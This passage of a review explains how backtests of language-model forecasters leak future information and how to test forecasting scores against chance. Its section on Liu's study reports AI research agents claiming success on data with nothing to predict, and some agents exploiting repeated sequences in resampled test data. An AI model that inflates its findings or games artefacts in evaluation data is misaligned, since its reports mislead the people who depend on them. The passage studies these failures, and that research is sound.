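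Finally, a backtest may use data that was revised later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which later made drastic changes to its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer give the original figures, so a backtest set in 2000 may supply the model with numbers that no investor had then.

### Outcomes in the training text

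When a language model forecasts world events, its training text may already contain the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes how this happens with company news. The training text often includes both an announcement and later articles on how the share price reacted, so the model learns to associate the two. If someone then asks it to forecast the price from the announcement alone, it may repeat the reported reaction.

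Sarkar and Vafa developed a direct test for lookahead bias. They split an outcome into the best forecast from the permitted information and a remainder that can't be predicted from that information. Lookahead bias is a correlation between the model's forecasts and this remainder. The remainder usually can't be observed separately, so they look for outcomes that consist almost entirely of it. If a model forecasts these successfully, it must have had information from outside the permitted set.

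Sarkar and Vafa's first application used the opening 2,000 characters of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019. They instructed Llama 2 70B, whose training text ran into 2022 or later, to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available up to the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak", which were already in use, appeared in 8.0% of answers about 2020, compared with 2.2% when they ran the same exercise on calls from late 2018 and asked about 2019. When they added "supply chain" to the list, the shares were 26.6% and 19.7%. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because companies may have had other reasons to worry more about supply chains in late 2019.

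The other application concerns accuracy in 732 contested races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. Sarkar and Vafa gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates in each race and asked which was more likely to win. Political scientists commonly treat the winner of a very close race as unpredictable beforehand, but the model picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time even when the margin of victory was as small as 0.5% to 2%. Information from the future leaked in, though some of it may have come through the biographies instead of the training text. Sarkar and Vafa took the biographies from Ballotpedia and do not report whether the text predated each election.

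Success in predicting an event proves leakage if the event really was unpredictable, but failure does not prove that the model is free of leakage, since it may have absorbed other outcomes. The same logic applies to running the whole workflow on data with nothing to predict, a test that also detects errors unrelated to time.

Telling the model to use only earlier information helps only partly. Without this instruction, "COVID-19" appeared in 12.2% of the answers about 2020, and the instruction removed a little under half of the mentions. Removing names and dates does not work reliably either. GPT-4 identified the company from 70% of extracts with the company's name removed, and from 61% when Sarkar and Vafa removed product names too.

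Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how the instruction affects forecasting scores. They gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and compared questions that resolved before every model's training cutoff (the date its training text ends) with questions that resolved after all the cutoffs. Telling the models to use only information from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where the outcomes probably received more coverage.

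Reading the models' written reasoning does not reveal the leakage. Models trained to reason at length produced reasoning free of later facts 98.8% of the time, but their gap was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. These gaps may be partly due to the later questions being harder, not just to leakage.

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) estimates how likely a prompt is to have appeared in the model's training data and checks whether forecasts are more accurate when that likelihood is high. A positive correlation indicates lookahead bias, though it would be misleading if familiar companies were easier to forecast for reasons unrelated to lookahead.

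### Pages that changed after their date

Forecasting systems also search the web, and a backtest has to hide everything published after the forecast date. Many backtests use a search engine's date filter for this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, with roughly 100 pages per question. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions with Google's filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's.

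Their examples show why filtering by date fails. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter returned a missile database first published in 2017, which its owners updated until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of US-Iran conflict that ran to 2025 answered a question about whether there would be a war by 2024, because it listed none.

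El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of these pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only pages free of later information, so leak-free pages barely helped. With pages that strongly indicated or stated the answer, it scored 0.108. They chose only questions for which at least one page gave the answer away, so the drop measures the effect of a leak when one occurs, not the average effect across all questions. The same model also judged which pages leaked, though it agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample.

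Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded search results while questions on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi were still open. After the questions settled, they repeated the same searches with date filters for 60 of the questions and had one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, forecast from each set of results.

| Search results | Questions whose results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
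|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, repeated later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% in the first row is mostly false alarms and facts that were already public, such as a review score that had already passed the threshold in the question. On the full set of questions, the market price scored 0.176. A backtest with the filtered Exa results would therefore have shown this model beating the market by a wide margin, when it does worse than the market if given no information from the future.

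A search engine can leak information from the future even if every page it returns is old, because present-day software ranks the pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got an article about how the Electoral College works, which has little connection with that date apart from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Results for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. They strongly suspect leakage in such cases but cannot confirm it.

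### Questions that give away their answers

The choice of questions in a backtest can leak their answers. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 on resolved questions could include this one only if the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that anyone could use this kind of reasoning to answer at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. An evaluation can prevent this by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the evaluation date.

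Questions written afterwards from news reports have another bias, since news mostly covers things that happened. One such set asks whether someone will find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the amount of detail suggests the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on the wording of questions like this, with no other documents, and it was up to about 80% accurate. On questions that people had written in advance on Metaculus and Manifold, the same method was 55% and 59% accurate, against a baseline of 50%. News-based sets also miss some questions. If a company closed early in 2025, few articles would prompt anyone to ask about its revenue later that year, though forecasters in 2024 could reasonably have asked. The correct answer would have been zero.

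### Checking dates and freezing the documents

The simplest remedy is to record when a forecaster could first have used each input, rather than the period it describes, and exclude anything later than the forecast date. For ordinary time series, this catches revised figures, full-sample scaling and training outcomes that were not yet complete. It doesn't catch missing cases, because a firm removed from the data has no date to check. It is also much weaker for web pages. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had a date, and 6.7% of the dated ones had a date later than the day of collection. Deleting pages that obviously contain later information is only a partial fix. Paleka and colleagues point out that an edited page may originally have pointed to the wrong answer, so deleting it could remove evidence that would have misled an honest forecaster.

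A stronger remedy is to store the documents before the outcome is known. In *Backtesting with LLMs*, the forecasting company FutureSearch describes saving 10,000 to 20,000 web pages when it poses a question and, in later tests, letting the model search only those pages.

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used the discussion site Reddit instead, because an archive keeps its posts in monthly files that do not change. Their collection has about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 forums between January 2024 and January 2026. Each forecast has a cutoff, and the database excludes anything written later. The cutoff is the day before the market closes or the archive's last day, 31 January 2026, whichever comes first. For most questions it was the latter, and the median gap between cutoff and close was 23 days. They tested nine open-weight models on 216 resolved Polymarket questions,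 with and without access to the archive. All the models predate the events.

Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. The best, Qwen3-32B, went from 0.234 to 0.179, a 23% reduction, while the ninth got worse, from 0.256 to 0.318. The gains came mainly from sports, awards and trading, where people discussed concrete facts in advance. The archive made forecasts worse on entertainment questions. Most of these asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always no, but the models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence for yes.

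Ye and colleagues blocked the two obvious ways for future information to get in, but their choice of questions may have opened another. An automated check with access to the outcomes searched the Reddit archive and scored how strongly it supported the correct answer. They kept only questions with strong evidence, so the test probably favours cases where reading Reddit helps. They also balanced the answers between yes and no, although 83% of the original markets resolved to no. Always forecasting the share of yes answers would have scored 0.14 on the original pool, where that share was 17%, but scores 0.25 on the balanced set, where it is 50%. They do not report a score for the market price, so the results cannot show whether any model beat the market.

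Freezing the documents does not remove an outcome from the model's training text. Live search software that ranks the stored pages can also leak information from the future.

### Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

A model may forecast events from before its training cutoff better than later events even without leakage, so this comparison is much weaker evidence of leakage than it looks. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in their training data. They then split each model's questions at the median resolution date. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, with gaps of up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to a crowd forecast. The probable cause is that the training text held more legitimate background on events soon after the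 cutoff, and that background became out of date, though an auditor would normally read the gap as leakage.

They also prove that no one can tell from forecasts and outcomes alone how much leakage has improved a score. If a model's Brier score before the cutoff is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and adding more questions of the same kind does not narrow the range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff therefore do not prove that a backtest is free of leakage.

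Separating leakage from the recency effect requires an outside reference. The cutoff is one such reference. Legitimate background information should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. The other is a second model that could not have seen the outcomes but whose background information fades in the same way. The change in the second model's score estimates the recency effect, and the rest of the first model's change is leakage.

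Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by planting a leak. They continued training two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens, including invented news documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The leak improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01 when one document per question stated the outcome and by 0.063 when 64 did. At the artificial cutoff, the jump was 0.052 for the copy with the leak and 0.012 for the other. The jump overstated the true average inflation, which was 0.024, because most of the planted outcomes were "no" and the copy with the leak had also learned to favor "no", which hurt its later forecasts. The jump is therefore more reliable for detecting a leak than for measuring its size.

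On real models, the tests showed one clear signal, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, but only 60 questions fell on one side of that date. Four leading models, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with other companies' models. The tests could have missed inflation smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions after both cutoffs they scored 0.23 and 0.21, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was not simply the better forecaster. Leakage may account for only part of the difference, though, because DeepSeek-V3.2's later training text also included more legitimate background on late 2024.

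All of these comparisons depend on the cutoff date being right. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in its instructions that the cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that this may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. They recommend either adding a few months to the stated cutoff or using the model's release date, which is a firm limit as long as nobody updates the model or its standing instructions afterwards.

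Researchers can also measure leakage by training models with a known cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text up to the previous year with models trained on text up to 2024, using each to trade shares based on news headlines. With DatedGPT's own instruction-trained model, the strategy earned 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) without lookahead and 33.0 with it. With a fine-tuned model from another family, it earned 5.9 and 9.7. Lookahead therefore accounted for about 14% of the higher figure for the first model and 39% for the second. Such models are costly to train, and a leak-free score for one of them does not show how much leakage affects a different, larger model.

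### Forecasting before the outcome exists

Even a backtest without leaks may not predict live performance. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions come from prediction markets where people had been betting for months. The crowd's forecast may be in the training text or the search results, and a model that copies it will match the crowd without any forecasting ability. The topics are also skewed towards what each platform's users like, such as cryptocurrency prices and sport on Polymarket. Newer models have cutoffs closer to their release dates, so the remaining questions are mostly short-range ones that resolve soon after the cutoff.

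Outcomes from one period can also share a hidden cause. Paleka and colleagues imagine a fair coin, tossed once out of sight, that determines whether a second coin lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. An honest forecaster gives 50% for every toss of the second coin and has a log loss of 0.69 either way. A forecaster who always says 67% gets 0.64 if the hidden toss went one way and 0.87 if it went the other. This is worse on average, but over many tosses a gambler who guessed the hidden toss correctly nearly always beats the honest forecaster. The 2024 US presidential election could play the role of the hidden toss for many questions about 2025, so a good score from a single period may reflect one lucky guess. Testing over several periods with different starting dates would expose this.

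The remaining remedy is to ask about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, does this continuously with questions from prediction markets and databases, according to Epoch AI. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable.

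Metaculus runs a live forecasting contest between humans and programs. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The margin was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By then, papers were already claiming, based on backtests, that language models could beat superforecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites leaks in those backtests as a reason to distrust the claims.

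Tao and colleagues recorded search results every two days for 150 questions that opened in September 2026. After the outcomes were known, they replayed the records to four models released before the questions opened. On the 144 settled questions, the models' final forecasts scored between 0.217 and 0.244, against 0.176 for the market price (lower is better). The best model's score was therefore 13% better than always answering 50%, but 23% worse than the market's. Without documents, none of the models beat always answering 50%. Changing the search service moved one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 between the best and worst models, so a live contest in which each system does its own searching may mostly compare search services.

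Live testing removes leakage of the outcome, except when the answer is already public by the time someone asks. It is slow, and the first ForecastGym questions all closed within two weeks, so they provide no evidence about longer horizons. Live testing also doesn't stop forecasters from copying the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined ForecastBench's market questions, for which each forecaster receives the current market price. As of 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it after correcting for the number tested. A program that only repeated the price would have ranked near the top on those questions.

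## Testing the score against chance

A model can beat a good reference forecast on leak-free data by luck. To judge how likely that is, people work out how often a worthless forecast would score as well. Over *n* independent cases, the correlation between a worthless forecast and the outcomes varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, so 95% of the time it lies within 1.96/√*n* of zero. For 500 cases that limit is about 0.09, and a correlation beyond it is significant at the 5% level.

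The limit is too low if the forecast and the outcome both drift slowly, or if someone tried many forecasts and kept the best. Each problem makes the other worse.

### Two series that drift

In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer correlated the activity of about 40,000 neurons in mouse brains with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum. About 70% of the neurons correlated significantly with one of them, and about 35% still did after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. He was showing that the standard test fails for such data. Prices and neural activity both change slowly, so each record consists of a few long swings, which can easily line up by chance. The test treats every reading within a swing as independent evidence.

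The size of the error is easy to estimate if each series has an autocorrelation (the correlation between a value and the next one) that fades geometrically. If the autocorrelations are *a* and *b*, values *k* steps apart have correlations *aᵏ* and *bᵏ*. The variance of the correlation between two unrelated series is then about

(1/*n*) × (1 + 2*ab* + 2*a*²*b*² + …) = (1/*n*) × (1 + *ab*)/(1 − *ab*),

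which is the variance that independent cases would give if there were only

*n*(1 − *ab*)/(1 + *ab*)

of them. This is the effective sample size. With *n* = 500 and *a* = *b* = 0.95 it is about 26, and the 5% limit for the correlation rises from 0.09 to 0.39. Someone who kept using 0.09 would get a false alarm about two times in three.

In this formula *a* and *b* appear only as a product, so if either is zero, the effective sample size is the full *n*, however slowly the other series drifts. For two random walks, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the formula gives zero. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) goes through this case, which Granger and Newbold made famous in 1974 as spurious regression. Phillips showed in 1986 that the estimated slope between two unrelated random walks doesn't settle towards zero as the record grows, so collecting more data doesn't fix the problem.

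Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, points out that such regressions usually have obviously autocorrelated errors, which a careful researcher would notice and correct for before estimating again. In his simulations of several typical cases, the corrected tests gave false alarms at close to the intended rate. But *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) traces the problem to three sources (a steady trend, high autocorrelation and a trend that breaks), and correcting for autocorrelation directly addresses only the second.

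Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, tried a correction of this kind on simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted and sometimes shifted from one level to another. He predicted each series from its own previous value and kept only the residuals. Slow trends remained, and unrelated series still passed as related too often. Real recordings can be harder to correct. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of an electrode that moves and loses a neuron after 100 trials. If most stimuli in those trials happened to be on the left, the neuron would seem to respond to the left. The electrode's position is a hidden state, and its movement causes a sudden loss of signal rather than the gradual drift that the correction assumes.

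### A hidden drift in expected returns

Share returns are vulnerable to this problem even though their autocorrelation from one month to the next is close to zero. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2003) show why in *Is Stock Return Predictability Spurious?* A return is the sum of an expected return, which nobody observes, and a surprise. If the expected return drifts slowly, it is an omitted state, and the surprises hide its persistence. If the predictor also drifts, the effective sample size can be smaller than the real one.

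Take the most extreme case that they simulated. The expected return has an autocorrelation of 0.99 and supplies 10% of the variance of returns. Returns one month apart then have a correlation of only 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, which is easy to overlook in a few hundred months of data. But the correlation takes years to fade. If an unrelated predictor also has an autocorrelation of 0.99, the earlier sum gives a variance

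1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.98/(1 − 0.98) ≈ 11

times as large as the standard test assumes. The standard deviation is 3.3 times as large, so the t-ratio (the estimated slope divided by its standard error) would have to exceed about 6.5, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. In Ferson and colleagues' simulations, the required value was 4.04 with 350 months of data and 6.08 with 2,000. The slopes themselves were right on average. The error was in the standard errors, which were too small.

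They then tried several repairs in the same setting. A repair that worked would bring the required t-ratio back to about 1.96.

| Method | 60 months | 350 months | 2,000 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard errors | 2.24 | 4.04 | 6.08 |
| Newey–West standard errors, lags chosen automatically | 2.71 | 3.87 | 4.62 |
| Newey–West standard errors, 20 lags | 3.81 | 3.77 | 4.17 |
| Last month's return as an extra predictor | 2.19 | 3.74 | 5.49 |
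| Predictor minus its average over the previous 12 months | 2.06 | 2.28 | 2.33 |

Newey–West standard errors allow for correlation between errors up to a chosen number of months apart. They would work with enough lags and enough data, but the surprises make up 90% of the variance of returns and mask the slow-moving part, so the usual rule chooses too few lags. Adding many more makes the standard errors imprecise. Using last month's return to correct the problem fails for a similar reason, since that return is mostly surprise and contains little information about the expected return.

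Subtracting the predictor's recent average works much better because it reduces the predictor's persistence, which the analyst can observe, and leaves the unobservable persistence of the expected return unchanged. It may discard useful information if the predictor's slow-moving level matters, but Ferson and colleagues expect it to lose less than taking month-to-month changes would.

One study collected 13 predictors of American share returns from nine well-known studies, including interest rates, dividend yields and the ratio of companies' book value to their market value. Eight had t-ratios above 2. After allowing for a hidden expected return as persistent as the predictor, the t-ratios required for significance ranged from 2.03 to 3.68, and six of the eight were still significant. Spurious regression alone therefore explains only a small part of the published evidence of predictability.

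Spurious regression bias does much more damage when combined with a search for predictors. An earlier working paper, *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?* (2002), simulates an analyst who tries some of 500 economic series, drawn at random from a collection of 10,866, and keeps the one that fits returns best, when none has any real connection with returns. If the analyst had tried just five series, none of the eight results would have been significant. The Treasury bill yield had the largest t-ratio (3.58 in absolute value), but it would have lost significance after a search of four series if the expected return had an autocorrelation of 0.95, and after a search of two if the autocorrelation was 0.97.

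Searching for predictors makes spurious predictability worse because it favours persistent series. Their t-ratios spread more widely around zero, so the largest one probably belongs to a persistent series. The median autocorrelation was 2% for the 500 random series and 95% for the 13 published predictors. A search among worthless series would produce this pattern, but a genuine predictor of a persistent expected return would also be persistent. The later performance of some predictors is also consistent with such a search. The dividend yield, for example, became prominent in the 1980s and apparently stopped working after 1990.

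The bias appears only if expected returns vary. If they were constant, returns would have no hidden drift, and a persistent predictor would not bias the test. So, leaving the search aside, the eight significant results are valid evidence that expected returns change over time, but poor evidence that any particular predictor tracks the change, which is what an investor needs to know.

Later econometric tests allow for persistent predictors, but most handle only one predictor at a time. *Serial-Dependence and Persistence Robust Inference in Predictive Regressions* (2025) reports that a method which works well with one predictor may not work well with even a few more.

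### The best of many candidates

Searching over many candidates inflates the best score even without drift. Here *z* is the number of standard errors by which a result differs from zero. For a candidate with no predictive power, |*z*| averages 0.80 and exceeds 1.96 in 5% of cases. Among 100 independent candidates of this kind, the chance that at least one has |*z*| above 1.96 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

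A common approximation for the average largest |*z*| among *K* candidates is √(2 ln 2*K*), which gives 3.3 for *K* = 100. The exact average is about 2.75, noticeably lower, because the approximation keeps only the leading term of a longer formula. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) ran 1,000 simulations for each *K*. Each simulation generated unpredictable returns, picked the best of *K* worthless strategies on the earlier part of the record, and scored it on the later part, which is called walk-forward evaluation.

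| Candidates *K* | √(2 ln 2*K*) | Average \|*z*\| of the winner, search period | Average \|*z*\| of the same strategy, later period | Winner significant in the search period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 2.45 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 3.26 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

The winner's advantage vanishes on later data. The winner's |*z*| grows slowly with *K*, so a rough count of the candidates tried is still useful. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.7.

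The correlation implied by a given *z* depends on the effective sample size. With 500 independent cases, a *z* of 2.75 corresponds to a correlation of 0.12, which explains 1.5% of the variance. With an effective sample of 26, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The best-scoring of 100 slowly drifting predictors with no predictive value could therefore seem to explain a quarter of the variance.

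If the number of candidates is known, a stricter significance threshold can correct for it. For 100 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is a |*z*| of 3.48. Corrections of this kind can work for very large pools. *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates* (2023) presents a test that examines predictors one at a time on later data. In simulations with 500 observations, its false-alarm rate was almost the same for 10, 50 and 500 candidates. But the number of candidates is often unclear, because automated tuning tries variants that nobody counts and many analysts may have already searched the same historical data.

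Counting every variant can also be too strict, because variants of one idea tend to succeed and fail together. Nikolopoulos estimates an effective number of candidates by dividing *K*² by the sum of all the squared entries in their correlation matrix. For 500 strategies in 10 equal groups of identical ones, the formula gives 10. The average winning |*z*| for these strategies was 1.90, the same as for 10 independent candidates, compared with 3.26 for 500 independent ones.

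The formula is unreliable when candidates are similar but not identical. In one of his simulations, all 500 strategies had a correlation of 0.6 with one another. The effective number was 2.8, which would imply an average winning |*z*| of about 1.3, but the actual average was 2.56 because 40% of each strategy's variance was independent of the others, and the search had 500 draws of that part to choose from. The same thing happened when he tuned XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, with 400 settings. The effective number was 2.9, yet the winner was significant in the search period 88% of the time, although there was no real effect to find. An effective number close to 1 therefore doesn't justify skipping the correction.

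### Running the whole workflow on data with nothing to predict

Counting candidates is unnecessary if one can repeat the entire search on data where the right answer is "nothing". Nikolopoulos turns this into an audit:

1. Fix the complete workflow, from preparing the data through tuning and selection to the final trading decisions.
2. Generate artificial returns from five processes. Four have no predictable direction: plain noise, volatility that switches between calm and turbulent periods, volatility that rises and falls gradually, and returns driven by a single market-wide factor. In the fifth, recorded prices bounce between the buying and the selling price, so recorded returns tend to reverse although the underlying value is unpredictable.
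3. Run the workflow on many artificial records from each process, searching on the earlier part and scoring the winner on the later part.
4. Reject the workflow if its later score exceeds a simulated limit for any process. Because there are five chances to fail, each limit uses a fifth of the overall significance level.
5. Run a surviving workflow on the real data, split in the same way. Subtract the winner's |*z*| in the later period from its |*z*| in the search period, and compare this gap with the gaps that the same workflow produces on data with nothing to predict.

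The formal rule sets the simulated limit in step 4 by running the audited workflow itself on artificial data. A workflow with a leak would do well in all those runs and so raise its own limit. The paper's simulations avoid this problem by taking the limits from a strategy that trades at random.

Here is how often four strategies had a significant result (|*z*| above 1.96):

| Strategy | Plain noise, search period | Plain noise, later period | Bouncing prices, later period |
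|---|---|---|---|
| Trades at random | 6.0% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Best of 100 worthless predictors | 99.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Bets that each return will reverse | 5.6% | 4.1% | 100% |
| Sees the next return in advance | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test on artificial data detects the leak everywhere. It does not detect the search through 100 predictors, because the later period is separate from the search and the winning predictor does badly there. That result is correct for the later score, but reporting the strategy's search-period score would still mislead people, and only the gap in step 5 shows this. Recorded prices in the fifth process are predictable, so a claim that the reversal strategy forecasts the next recorded price would be true. The audit rejects the claim that a trader could profit from that forecast.

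The gap is harder to interpret than Nikolopoulos suggests. A worthless strategy that nobody selected has an average gap of about zero, so a small gap is not evidence of skill. A large gap is not always due to selection, because a real signal gives a larger *z* over a longer period. The strategy that uses the next return has a |*z*| of 51.7 in the search period and 42.4 later, a gap of 9.4 that involves no selection. Nikolopoulos also reports the ratio of the two scores, but for 1,000 candidates the text gives 5.12 and the table gives 3.33, and he advises against comparing ratios across studies. The plain score on the later period is more informative than the gap or the ratio.

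The later score often misses real signals. He simulated ten years of daily returns that continue in the same direction after unusually large moves, then audited the winning rule by testing whether it was significant over the last 40% of the record. When continuation followed any move of more than one standard deviation, the audit detected it 96% of the time at a strength of 0.15 and 16% of the time at 0.05. When continuation followed only moves of more than three standard deviations, the audit detected it 6.5% of the time even at a strength of 0.25, barely above the false-alarm rate. Failure to detect a rare pattern in ten years of data is therefore almost no evidence that the pattern doesn't exist.

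Nikolopoulos concludes from his case studies that many apparent findings are artefacts, but the three he reports give this little support. In the first, a deep-learning model for an S&P 500 fund earned 0.39% a year more than holding the fund, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.93). The model traded more often in turbulent markets, and it did the same on artificial returns with no predictable direction, so its activity was a response to volatility. This is a useful diagnosis, but the model had no apparent success that could be an artefact. In the second study, a strategy that ranked portfolios of shares had a *z* of 3.15, and 2.71 after he removed the returns due to three standard risk factors, so most of the performance remained. In the third, he tested whether assigning days to folds at random would inflate the measured accuracy of a volatility forecast. The model explained 21.2%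 of the variance with random folds and 21.1% in a proper test on later data.

The audit also has a gap that matters for hidden state, because none of its five processes contains a persistent expected return. The bias that Ferson and colleagues described does not arise without one, so a workflow that reliably picks persistent but irrelevant predictors could pass all five. Their simulated returns would make a suitable sixth process, because those returns are predictable, but not from any of the candidate predictors that the workflow may use. Artificial data tests only for the errors that its designer thought of. People can also tune a workflow until it passes a known set of processes, so Nikolopoulos recommends drawing the processes' parameters at random and keeping the final set private.

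The workflow being tested can include the person or program that decides whether a result is good enough. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four AI research agents 700 months of simulated returns and eight candidate predictors. The agents could build any model, then had to predict whether it would forecast better than the average of past returns. In 110 samples with no predictability, they predicted success in 16% (GPT-6.1 Sol), 34% (Claude Opus 5.5), 35% (Qwen3-32B) and 44% (GPT-6.1 Terra). A conventional test with Newey–West standard errors and a correction for the number of predictors gave a false alarm in 8% of the same samples.

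The agents found more real predictors than the conventional test in some cases, but largely because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the conventional test to match each agent's false-alarm rate, none of the three commercial agents clearly beat it, and Qwen3-32B did worse. He then added one sentence to the commercial agents' instructions, telling them to predict success only if they would reject chance at the 5% level after allowing for everything they had tried. False alarms fell to between 0% and 3%, but detection of a real predictor that explained 1% of the variance also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 71% to 15% for Terra and from 59% to 6% for Sol. The conventional test detects about 25% when set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the two GPT models, Terra and Sol, had become less sensitive than an equally strict test. A sentence about earlier research also had a large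 effect. In a mixed set of samples, some with a real predictor, Sol predicted success in 19% after reading that such forecasts were very unlikely to work and in 59% after reading that research supported them.

### Shifting, swapping and resampling

Generating artificial data requires a model of how the real data arises. The alternative is to rearrange the real data so that any link between forecast and outcome disappears but the slow drift in each remains, then check whether the actual score is unusual compared with scores from the rearranged data. Each method preserves different properties of the data.

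| Method | What it needs | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust standard errors | Dependence that is short, or strong enough to detect | A slow hidden drift under heavy noise |
| Block resampling | Blocks longer than the dependence, and many of them | Long memory, and models that recognise repeated stretches |
| Shifted series | At least one series with no systematic change over the record | A trend that appears in every such record |
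| Swapped series | Several independent records made under the same conditions | Lasting differences between the records |
| Fresh random inputs | An input that the experimenter set by a known random rule | Little, but it does not apply to inputs that people only observed |
| Artificial data | A realistic model of the data without the supposed signal | Any mechanism the model leaves out |

**Block resampling.** The analyst cuts a record into blocks, draws blocks at random with replacement, and joins them into a new record of the same length. This preserves dependence only within each block. To compare a model with a reference forecast, one can resample the differences between their errors and see how much the average difference varies. If the autocorrelation from one month to the next is 0.99, values 100 months apart still have a correlation of 0.37, so a 350-month record contains only about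 three blocks of adequate size. Shorter blocks break up the drift and make the variation look too small.

Resampled returns can also contain a signal that the original process lacked. Liu at first built some of his test data by resampling stretches from a fixed pool of past shocks. Some of the agents' models detected repeated sequences and used what followed the first occurrence to forecast what followed the second. Terra submitted models of this kind in 17, 19 and 5 runs under three versions of the instructions. Liu therefore based his main error rates on freshly generated random shocks.

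**Shifting.** If a forecast tracks an outcome, it should match the outcome better at the right time than when it is shifted a few steps earlier or later. Harris takes the middle part of one series and measures its association with the other series at the correct alignment and at every shift of up to 19 steps in either direction. The result is significant at the 5% level only if the association is stronger at the correct alignment than at all 38 shifts. The 5% limit on false alarms is guaranteed if one of the series is stationary, meaning that the probabilities of its possible histories don't depend on when the record starts. In his simulations, false alarms occurred in just under 3% of cases. When there was a real link, the test detected it every time for a variable that alternated between two values, and 89% of the time for a continuous, slowly drifting one. The lower rate is probably due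 to the drift, since a series that changes slowly looks much the same a few steps later.

A popular variant moves the end of the series to the beginning to avoid discarding data. This creates a jump where the two ends meet, which makes the shifted series artificially bad at prediction, so the real alignment looks special when it isn't. Scrambling the phases of a series' frequencies has the opposite problem, because it forces the start and end to match. Both methods gave far more false alarms than the plain shift.

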